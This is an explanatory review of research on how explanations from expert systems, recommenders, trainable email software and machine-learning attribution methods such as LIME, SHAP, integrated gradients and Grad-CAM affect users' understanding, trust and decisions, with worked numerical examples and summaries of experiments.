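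*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) tested whether making explanations easier to reach affected their use and users' decisions. Twenty-six experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a financial analysis problem. Both versions of the system contained the same information, but one presented its explanations as ordinary text, while the other let users click through to more detail. Both professionals and students asked for more of the deeper explanations when they could click. The clickable version also led to more accurate decisions. This result shows that easier access helped, but not how users would have done without explanations, because both versions included them.

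Gregor and Benbasat recommended that designers show explanations automatically if they can do so without interrupting the user, and otherwise provide links to them. They also recommended explaining the specific case instead of writing in general terms. These changes would reduce the effort of using explanations, but people who see nothing odd in the system's advice may still pay little attention to them. In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993), Dhaliwal found that people opened the most explanations when they agreed moderately with the system, and the fewest when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all.

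This pattern can limit how well explanations expose mistakes. If the user and the system make the same mistake, the user agrees with the advice and has little reason to look at the explanation. If the system is right and the user strongly disagrees, the user may dismiss the advice without finding out why the system gave it.

### Explanations and accuracy

Dhaliwal's experiment was one of the few to measure accuracy as well as opinions. Eighty novices and experts used a financial-analysis system to make judgments under uncertainty. People who used feedback explanations more judged more accurately but did not find the system more useful. Those who used feedforward explanations more rated it as more useful but were no more accurate.

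The participants chose how many explanations to open, so the accuracy result may have another cause. Careful people may open more explanations and also make better judgments for other reasons. To rule this out, an experimenter has to decide who gets explanations.

Accuracy is also hard to define in finance or auditing, where often no later event proves an auditor right. *The Impact of an Expert System as a Decision Aid on Learning*, a thesis on auditors, discusses consensus, which accounting researchers have used as a substitute. A judgment scores well if it matches what other professionals would say. This measure can favor an expert system, because its rules come from professionals too. A person who copied the system's advice without thinking might match the consensus very well, including any mistakes the profession shares.

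The evidence from medicine is firmer. In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (1993), Suermondt and Cooper ran an experiment in anesthesia in which they controlled who received explanations and asked an anesthesiologist to judge every diagnosis. The system, ALARM, was a research prototype that helped doctors interpret the monitors during surgery. It was a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by arrows that represent probabilities, such as how likely a reading is if the patient has a certain problem. Its 37 variables described the heart and lungs. When someone entered the readings, ALARM calculated how likely each of several emergencies was.

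An invented example shows why such results can be puzzling. Suppose a breathing tube has a 1% chance of being blocked before anyone looks at the monitors, so the odds are 1 to 99. The airway pressure is high, which is 20 times as likely with a blocked tube as without one, so the odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The oxygen reading is normal, which is only a quarter as likely with a blocked tube as without one. If the two readings are otherwise independent, the odds fall to 5 to 99, or about 5%. A doctor who has noticed the high pressure but sees only the final 5% may think the network failed to account for the pressure.

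Suermondt and Cooper's program, INSITE, could show which findings supported a conclusion, which conflicted with it and which had the most influence. It could also describe the chain of reasoning from a finding to a diagnosis.

Six residents and seven fourth-year medical students each worked through ten cases. Each case had a short description of the patient and nine monitor readings. The participant wrote the possible diagnoses and the next step, consulted ALARM, and then answered the same questions again. For half the cases, which Suermondt and Cooper assigned at random, the participant could also ask INSITE for explanations. This produced 65 pairs of answers with explanations and 65 without.

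| Cases in which the participant... | Without explanations (of 65) | With explanations (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| ended with a larger share of wrong diagnoses | 6 | 0 |
| ended with a smaller share of wrong diagnoses | 13 | 16 |
| became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |

The explanations mainly kept people from adding mistakes after they consulted ALARM, and did much less to remove mistakes they had already made. The confidence figures come from the anesthesiologist's interpretation of the actions that participants proposed. A simpler measure, based on which of four kinds of action they chose, showed no significant difference. Explanations made the advice clearer, but they did not lead people to rate it as more helpful.

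Suermondt and Cooper called this a pilot study, and it was small. Their statistical tests also treated the 130 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 13 people. Still, the study is better evidence than the survey or the auditors' opinions, because it compares the same people's diagnoses with and without explanations.

### When the advice is always right

Before the experiment, Suermondt and Cooper checked that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten cases, so that the computer would not mislead the participants. As they pointed out, this meant that any participant who improved also agreed more with the computer. It is therefore impossible to tell whether explanations helped people judge the advice or only made them more willing to follow it.

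Suppose people have to accept or reject advice on questions with two possible answers. Without explanations, they accept 80% of correct advice and 50% of incorrect advice. An informative explanation helps them see whether the advice is sound, so they accept 90% of correct advice and only 30% of incorrect advice. A merely persuasive explanation makes them accept 90% of advice, correct or not.

| | Correct decisions if the advice is always right | Correct decisions if the advice is right 80% of the time |
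|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 74% |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 86% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 74% |

In an experiment where the advice is always right, both explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 90%. When the system is wrong one time in five, the informative explanation still helps a great deal, but the persuasive one is no better than no explanation because its gains and losses cancel out, as in the loan example. If the system were wrong more often, the persuasive explanation would make decisions worse.

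INSITE's explanations may well have been informative. Participants who saw them were more likely to rate ALARM's model as too simple, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak (*p* = 0.10). Suermondt and Cooper suggest that the explanations revealed how many possibilities the network left out. But a doctor can think a model is too simple and still accept its answer, and this experiment included no wrong answers to reject.

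Suermondt and Cooper thought that explanations worked by making ALARM's conclusions understandable and "therefore more credible" to people who had initially disagreed with them. This helps when the conclusion is correct, but it could also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis for an incorrect one from ALARM.

The experiments on acceptance and adherence have a similar gap. They show that people moved towards the system's advice, but they don't separate the cases where people should have done so from the cases where they shouldn't. Gregor and Benbasat's review concludes that well-designed explanations had improved performance and learning. But it also counts agreement and acceptance among the good effects of explanations, and whether they are good depends on how often the system is right. Dhaliwal and Benbasat's framework for future experiments sorted the possible effects into four categories: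 how people use explanations, what they learn, what they think of the system, and the judgments they make. None of these was specifically about whether people notice when the system is wrong.

Ordinary medical practice provided little evidence on whether explanations improved decisions, because doctors rarely used expert systems. Suermondt and Cooper wondered whether busy clinicians would ask for explanations or take the computer's conclusions for granted. Their top question for future research was whether explanations create false confidence or help people discard bad advice when the computer's conclusions are misleading. They would have needed to include some cases that ALARM got wrong to begin answering this question.

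## What did explanations do for users of recommenders and trainable software?

Someone who follows a film recommendation can judge it after watching the film, while an auditor may never find out whether a judgment was right. Researchers could therefore check whether a recommender's explanation had helped by comparing what a person expected of an item after reading the explanation with what the person thought after trying it. Recommenders also make many mistakes, whereas the anesthesia experiment with ALARM had included none.

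### Explaining a film recommendation

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's opinion of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose a user gives films 3.5 stars on average and has not seen a certain thriller. The program finds three "neighbors" who have seen it, and whose past ratings match the user's with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. They rated the thriller 1 star above their own averages, 1.5 above and 0.5 below. The program weights these differences by similarity:

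(0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.8

The recommender adds this to the user's average and predicts 4.3 stars. The calculation uses no information about the film itself, not even that it is a thriller. A friend would recommend the film by describing its plot or cast, but a faithful explanation of this prediction can only describe strangers' ratings.

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, tested which information people found convincing. They showed 78 users of MovieLens, their group's film recommender, 21 recommendations, each with a different display, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film. The display that scored highest was a bar chart of the neighbors' ratings, with the 4s and 5s grouped as good and the 1s and 2s grouped as bad. It averaged 5.25, against about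 4.5 for a recommendation with no extra information. A sentence about how often MovieLens had been right about the user's tastes did almost as well, although it gave no reason for recommending that film. A more elaborate graph, which also showed how similar each neighbor was to the user, scored slightly lower than the recommendation with no extra information.

These scores measure how much people wanted to see a film, not whether they would enjoy it. Herlocker and his colleagues tried to measure enjoyment in a second experiment, in which 210 users reported on films they had gone on to see. The experiment did not establish that explanations led to better choices. Still, in a closing survey, 86% of the users who had tried the explanations wanted MovieLens to add them.

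### Promotion and satisfaction

A display that makes every film look good will score well when researchers ask people what they want to see, but it will also lead them to choose bad films. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, called this effect promotion and contrasted it with satisfaction, which meant helping people judge accurately whether they will like an item.

To tell informative explanations from merely promotional ones, they had people rate an item from the explanation alone, try it, and rate it again. The two ratings should be close if the explanation was informative, and the first should be higher if it was merely promotional. The invented figures below show one reader's ratings, out of 5, of four books with three kinds of explanation.

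| | After reading the book | From explanation A | From explanation B | From explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Book 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Book 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Book 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average gap | | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of gap, ignoring sign | | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Explanation A is promotional because it makes the two bad books look good. B and C both have an average gap of zero, but only B is useful. With C, the reader underrates the good books and overrates the bad ones by the same amount, so the errors cancel out. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which shows whether the books people rated higher from the explanation were also the ones they rated higher afterwards.

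Their experiment had 34 participants and used LIBRA, a book recommender. They hid each book's title and author during the first rating so that participants would judge only the explanation. Participants then read about the book on Amazon, as a substitute for reading it, and rated it again. One explanation was a chart of neighbors' ratings, like the MovieLens winner. Another listed words in the book's description that matched the user's tastes, and another showed which of the user's own past ratings had most influenced the recommendation.

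The chart led people to overrate books by 0.74 points on average, and the ratings they gave from it had about zero correlation with their later ratings. With the other two explanations, the average gap was zero, and the correlations were 0.34 for the keywords and 0.23 for the past ratings. These correlations are weak, so even the better explanations left people guessing a good deal. The chart, which had been the most persuasive display in the MovieLens study, was the least informative of the three. This is not so surprising, because collaborative filtering recommends a book when the neighbors liked it. The chart will therefore look favorable for nearly every recommended book, and the user can't use it to tell the books apart.

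### Seven aims that can conflict

By 2012 researchers had evaluated recommender explanations for so many different purposes that their results were hard to compare. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, sorted the purposes into seven aims:

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | reveal how the recommendations come about |
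| Scrutability | give users a way to correct the system's mistakes |
| Trust | make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | lead users to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | get users to pick or purchase an item |
| Efficiency | save users time in choosing |
| Satisfaction | make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

In these terms, Bilgic and Mooney's "promotion" is persuasiveness and their "satisfaction" is effectiveness. An explanation can achieve one aim and miss another. For example, "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film even if the program used only other people's ratings. The explanation is then effective but not transparent. Transparency can also reduce trust if what users learn about the system gives them little confidence in it.

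Tintarev and Masthoff adopted the gap between ratings as their measure of effectiveness but ignored its sign, as in the last row of the table of books. They knew from their earlier work that users minded overrating an item more than underrating it, especially when it was expensive, like a camera or a holiday.

They then ran four experiments, three on films and one on cameras, to find out whether explanations work better when they are personalized. There was reason to expect this, because in the MovieLens study the display that mentioned a favorite actor had been persuasive on average, but responses varied a lot, perhaps because some filmgoers care about actors much more than others do. In one of the film experiments, the non-personalized explanation listed a film's genres and one other fact chosen at random, such as its average rating. The personalized explanation stated whether the user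 liked those genres and added the kind of fact the user had called most important, such as the leading actors. The baseline stated only that the film was among the top 250 in a well-known database.

This experiment exposed a weakness in measuring explanations by the gap between ratings. Participants could decline to rate a film if they felt they knew too little, and a missing rating produces no gap, so an explanation that leaves people unable to judge a film can look better than it is. Participants declined in 56% of cases with the baseline version, 15.2% with the personalized explanations and 4.3% with the non-personalized ones. The non-personalized explanations also had the smaller gaps, although in this experiment the difference could have been chance. Across the four studies, Tintarev and Masthoff concluded that personalization made explanations less effective, though it may have made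 users more satisfied. A designer who asked people which explanations they preferred might therefore have chosen the ones that helped them less.

In *The effects of transparency on trust* (2008), Cramer, Evers and colleagues had 60 people use a program that recommended artworks based on their ratings of other artworks. One version gave no explanation, another gave reasons for its recommendations, and a third rated the certainty that users would be interested. People accepted more recommendations when they were given reasons, but they did not trust the system more. The certainty ratings affected neither acceptance nor trust.

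Greater acceptance helps only if the recommendations are good, but a companion paper offers some evidence that users became more discerning. In *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) found that users' opinions of the system's competence were related to its actual competence only among users who saw the reasons for its recommendations. However, Tintarev and Masthoff object to how this line of work measured actual competence. It compared the features the program had used with the features people gave as reasons for their own favorite artworks. This comparison shows how well the program had modeled a person's tastes, but not whether the explanations helped anyone choose a better artwork.

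### Software that acts on what it senses

A recommender leaves the final choice to the user, but some programs act without the user's approval. Around 2000, researchers were building "context-aware" software, which used sensors to infer what people were doing and then acted on their behalf. For example, it might redirect a person's phone calls to whichever office they had walked into, or share notes among people at the same meeting.

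In 2001, Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that programs relying on sensors would often go wrong because the right action depends on things that sensors cannot detect. A program can record that a manager and her assistant are in the same room, but not whether she trusts the assistant with a particular document. So it has to leave some decisions to people, who can decide sensibly only if they understand what the program has inferred and what it is about to do.

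Their example of a system that gets this right is an ordinary thermostat. It cannot detect that someone has just come back from a run and finds the usual temperature too warm, but that person can turn the dial. The thermostat also displays its target temperature. If the target is reasonable and the room is still hot, the person can work out that the air conditioner is broken. Someone who could not see the setting, or did not know where the thermostat was, could not tell a fault from a bad setting.

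Bellotti and Edwards called what the thermostat provides "intelligibility". An intelligible system shows its users what it has sensed or inferred, how it reached that conclusion and what it is doing as a result. They paired this with accountability, which for them meant that people who use a system to do something that affects others should be identifiable. One of them had learned the importance of both from her experience with PEPYS, a research system that recorded people's movements around their laboratory and guessed, often wrongly, what they were doing. It gave the people it tracked no feedback, and she was surprised to find that it had tracked her before she volunteered to use it.

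A program that keeps explaining itself and asking permission could be unbearable, so Bellotti and Edwards proposed that the amount of interruption should depend on how much doubt there is. If the program is almost certainly right, it can act and give the user an easy way to correct it. If there is serious doubt, it should ask the user to confirm the action, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. They thought automatic correction in Microsoft Word annoyed people mainly because it was so hard to stop or undo.

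They also saw a problem in how programmers were building this software. Dey, Salber and Abowd had proposed a toolkit that kept the sensing components separate from the applications that used them. An application built this way might receive the message that a meeting had started, without any record of which sensors or rules had produced it. MYCIN could answer HOW because it kept a record of its rules, but this application would have no such record to use. The essay relied on reasoning and anecdotes like these, and it did not settle which explanations would help.

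Anind Dey, one of the toolkit's authors, later worked on that question with Brian Lim and Daniel Avrahami. They published the results in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). The explanations they compared answer different questions about a system. Suppose a wearable device uses heart rate, body temperature and walking pace to decide whether its owner is exercising:

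- **Why** did it say that I was exercising? Because your heart rate and your pace were both above certain levels.
- **Why not** the other answer? Because your pace was too high for it to conclude that you were resting.
- **How to** get a particular answer? It will report exercise whenever these conditions hold.
- **What if** my heart rate were lower? The user enters a value and sees what the device would conclude.

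More than 200 people saw examples of a system's inputs and outputs, with one kind of explanation or none, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. "Why" explanations produced the best understanding and increased trust. People who received "why not" explanations understood less but still performed adequately. The "how to" and "what if" explanations were less useful, even though they let users explore cases that have not occurred.

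This was a proxy task, since participants had to understand a system but not accomplish anything with it. They also studied the system because the experimenters told them to, whereas someone who owns such a device has to decide whether learning how it works is worth the effort. Owners are more likely to think it is if they can then make the device work better.

### Explanations that users can correct

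A group centered on Oregon State University pointed out that when a program learns from one person's behavior, such as how they file their email, the learned rules amount to a small computer program that nobody has written or checked. Only the person using it knows what it should do, so only they can debug it. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed a two-way exchange in which the software explains its predictions and users correct the explanations.

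The fullest version is EluciDebug, an email program that sorts messages into folders. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of Alice, an engineer who wants messages from her colleague Bob to go into a sports folder if they mention hockey and into a project folder if they concern work. If she only moved a message about hockey to the sports folder, the software might learn to put everything from Bob there. She could prevent this by telling it that the word "hockey" was the reason for the move.

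EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder and multiplies these probabilities together. For a given word and folder, the estimate is

(occurrences of the word + *p*) / (occurrences of all tracked words + the sum of their *p* values)

The number *p* is usually 1 for every word. It adds an imaginary occurrence of each word, so a word that has not yet appeared in a folder does not get a probability of zero. The designers proposed letting users change *p*.

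Suppose the program tracks ten words and has learned from five hockey messages and five baseball messages. The ten words occur 40 times in total in each folder. The program adds one to each word's count, so the denominator is 40 + 10 = 50. "Ice" appears once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, while "season" appears once in hockey and five times in baseball. A new message about hockey contains both words once. Its hockey score is 2/50 × 2/50 = 0.0016 and its baseball score is 1/50 × 6/50 = 0.0024, so the program gives baseball a 60% chance and puts the message in the wrong folder.

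The explanation shows "season" in the color for baseball and "ice" in the color for hockey. "Season" appears larger because it is three times as likely in the baseball folder as in the hockey folder, while "ice" is twice as likely in the hockey folder. The user can see what went wrong and drags up the hockey bar for "ice", which raises its *p* from 1 to 11. The table compares this with moving the message to the hockey folder.

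| | "Ice" in hockey | "Season" in hockey | Chance that the message is about hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2/50 = 0.040 | 2/50 = 0.040 | 40% |
| After raising "ice" | 12/60 = 0.200 | 2/60 = 0.033 | 74% |
| After moving the message instead | 3/52 = 0.058 | 3/52 = 0.058 | 62% |

Either action fixes this message. (The last figure also accounts for the hockey folder now holding six messages and the baseball folder five.) But moving the message also makes "season" look more like a hockey word, which the user did not intend and which could send later baseball messages to the wrong folder. Raising "ice" affects other messages too, but mainly those that contain the word.

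The correction works because the explanation shows the numbers that the classifier uses. Kulesza and colleagues divide this requirement into soundness, which means that everything in the explanation is true of the model, and completeness, which means that the explanation leaves out nothing important. Explaining a neural network as a decision tree would be less sound, and showing only the 10 most important of 10,000 words would be less complete. A sound and complete explanation of a large model would overwhelm people, so the designers made the model smaller. EluciDebug starts with only ten words, after tests showed that using 50 words sorted the messages no better.

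The other design principles concern the user's corrections. The program has to act on every correction, because people stop giving feedback if a system seems to ignore it. When a user later moves more messages, the program rescales *p* so that the growing word counts do not outweigh the earlier correction. It also immediately shows which predictions have changed and lets the user undo any number of changes. Undo matters because earlier experiments had shown that users' corrections can make a classifier worse.

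### The EluciDebug experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version of EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put messages in folders. Both versions started with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones, all from online discussion groups. Participants had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as they could.

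The measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few others.

| | Folders only | Explanations and word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the participant sorted | 182 | 47 |
| Messages the participant looked at | 296 | 151 |
| F1 score at the end | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score when the classifier uses every word in the sorted messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
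| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

On average, people with the full version added 34.5 words to the classifier and removed 7.4 of the original ten. Each of their actions improved the F1 score about twice as much as an action in the other group, and they did not report that the task was more work.

After the experiment, however, the researchers retrained each person's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had sorted, as many text classifiers do. The folders-only group then came out ahead (fourth row of the table), because its members had sorted nearly four times as many messages. When the groups were compared after equal numbers of actions, the folders-only group was never ahead. So word editing is most valuable when examples are scarce or slow to sort, and someone with plenty of examples that are quick to sort may do better just sorting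 them. The editing tools may even have distracted people from sorting, since three participants with the full version sorted no messages at all.

In the test of understanding, people had to explain how a similar classifier would sort short messages about swimming and tennis. On words that had no obvious link to a topic but happened to appear in the training messages, the group with explanations scored 6.8 points out of 8, against 2.8 for the other group. But the researchers had given only the first group a list of the classifier's important words to use during the test. Part of the difference may therefore come from having the list, rather than from what people had learned in the previous half hour.

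Both groups did badly on the other part of the classifier's reasoning, its tendency to favor the folder with more messages. The group with explanations scored 1.8 out of 8, although EluciDebug showed this tendency with every prediction. Participants could edit the words but not the effect of folder size, so they may have had little reason to notice it.

The two versions differed both in what they explained and in what users could change, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed on their own. Kulesza and colleagues doubted that explanations should be separated from the ability to make corrections. They expected people to be frustrated if explanations helped them see what was wrong but they couldn't fix it.

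### How often people want an explanation

Several people in the folders-only group complained that they did not know what the program based its predictions on. But they had half an hour to improve a classifier and nothing else to do. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important?*, studied low-cost intelligent software that people already used in their own lives. They first interviewed 21 people. Some felt they understood the software well enough without an explanation, and they tended to think that reading one would take more effort than it was worth. Then 14 people kept a diary for two weeks, and they wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

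This is compatible with the finding that 86% of MovieLens users wanted the site to add explanations, because the two figures measure different things. A person can be glad that explanations are available and still not want one on a typical evening, just as people who used expert systems often did not open the explanations they had. The diary study also covered software whose mistakes usually did little harm, so its result is weaker evidence of what a doctor with a doubtful diagnosis or an applicant refused by a bank would want.

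The EluciDebug researchers took Bunt and colleagues' earlier finding as a reason to put the explanation and the means of correction in the same place, so that users could benefit from the explanation immediately. They also suggested that a program could hide its explanations by default, as long as users could open them when a prediction looked wrong.

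## How do explanation methods for machine-learned models work?

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues tested a deep neural network on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs name the objects in photographs. The network's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports this result and says that people still had little insight into how such networks worked, so they had to improve them by trial and error. One of the paper's methods for understanding a network was to cover part of a photograph and measure how the network's output changed.

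Researchers had faced the same problem with much smaller networks in the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN turned a trained network into a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input. An ordinary tree-building algorithm has fewer recorded cases to learn from at each new branch. *X-TREPAN* (2015) describes how TREPAN queried the network about extra cases whenever a branch had too few. TREPAN always expanded the branch that would most improve the match between tree and network. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) contrasts this approach, which treats the network as a black box, with methods that derive rules from the network's individual connections.

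TREPAN tried to describe a whole network with a decision tree. A tree that closely matched a network with millions of adjustable numbers would probably be too large to read. The best-known methods of the 2010s instead explained one output at a time.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can explain a prediction by any classifier. If a classifier has decided that a message is about atheism, LIME works like this:

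1. List the words in the message. (For a photograph, divide it into patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make thousands of copies, each with some of the words removed at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model that adds up a score for each word, using only a few words. These scores are the explanation.

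LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the classifier. Each copy has weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. L is the local error, the sum over all copies of π × (*f* − *g*)². Ω is a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit on the number of words.

The choice of σ can change the explanation completely. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a made-up sickness score that is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, there are only four possible copies, so the fit can be done by hand:

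| Weight of a copy with one symptom removed | Weight of the copy with both removed | LIME's score for each symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

Each symptom seems to raise the sickness score when all four points have equal weight, because a patient with no symptoms scores 0. But if a small neighborhood gives most of the weight to points near this patient, each symptom seems to lower the score, because removing either one raises it from 2 to 5. No straight-line model fits all four points. Ribeiro and his colleagues acknowledged that a classifier can be too irregular for a linear explanation even near the case being explained, and suggested showing users an estimate of how well the explanation fits.

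### The user tests in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model without using human participants. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of those words.

They then asked people recruited online to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from old online discussions. The word "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were about atheism. The researchers trained the other after removing many such clues.

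| Accuracy | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| On other messages from the same discussions | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| On web pages about religion | 57.3% | 69.0% |

The usual accuracy test favored the worse of two classifiers. Most participants chose the better one after seeing LIME's explanations of six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each. They also did well with a cruder method that removed words until the prediction changed, but not as well as with LIME. In another test, people with no training in machine learning improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion over three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total.

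The best-known test used photographs of huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same ten with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
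| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, though a second look could hardly account for all of the change. The result is good evidence that LIME can help people with some training notice an obvious flaw. The students did not have to decide which individual predictions to accept, and the researchers had chosen a flaw that is easy to see in a highlighted patch. LIME would help less with a classifier that called every sepia photograph "retro", because no particular patch makes a photograph sepia.

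### SHAP and Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. SHAP applies the rule to a model's features, dividing among them the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

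For the patient with fever and cough, taking the starting score as 0, there are two orders:

| | Change from fever | Change from cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough first | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two scores add up to 2, the patient's sickness score. With *M* features, the score of feature *i* is

sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

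where |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first and third properties, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's calculation produce Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. When they explained the sickness score to people and asked them to divide the credit, the answers matched SHAP much better than they matched the other methods. This shows that SHAP divides credit as people do, which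 is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually estimates the scores from a sample. A lending model can't run without an income, so to leave that feature out, SHAP substitutes incomes from other people's records and averages the results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the choice of records is often random, so two runs can explain the same decision differently.

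Filling the gaps can also give weight to a feature that made no difference. Suppose a bank approves everyone who has a high income or good credit. Half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have good credit, so the bank approves 75%. For an applicant with high income and poor credit, SHAP gives income +0.375 and credit −0.125. But credit cannot affect the decision for anyone with a high income. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents similar cases where even exact SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter.

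### Saliency maps, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, while gradient methods use a neural network's internal calculations. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount, and training a network already involves calculating gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make saliency maps. They calculated the gradient of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to each pixel's three color values, and used the largest of the three gradients, ignoring signs, as the pixel's brightness on the map. The whole map requires only one backward pass through the network.

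Gradients can miss an input that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the input. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input:

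score of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − baseline*ᵢ*) × average gradient for *i* along the path

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the change in the output from the baseline.

For photographs the baseline is usually a black image, so a completely black pixel always scores zero, even if it is part of the animal that the network recognized. Integrated gradients can also differ from Shapley values. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".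 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique, and prove uniqueness under four different sets of conditions.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a later layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer contains many small grids, each recording where some pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get the grid's weight, multiplies the grids by their weights, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, often 14 by 14 squares, of the areas that support the class.

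Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backprop, a method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network and produces sharp outlines. In a test, 43 people looked at maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and tried to identify which kind each map was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backprop alone.

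Plain Grad-CAM also showed that a network trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles, a flaw that nobody had planted. The network learned this from its training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to those pictures, the network's accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

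### Do the maps depend on the network?

A saliency map that outlines a bird looks convincing because a person would point to the bird too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps reflected anything the network had learned. In one test, they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until all of them were random. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot in both tests.

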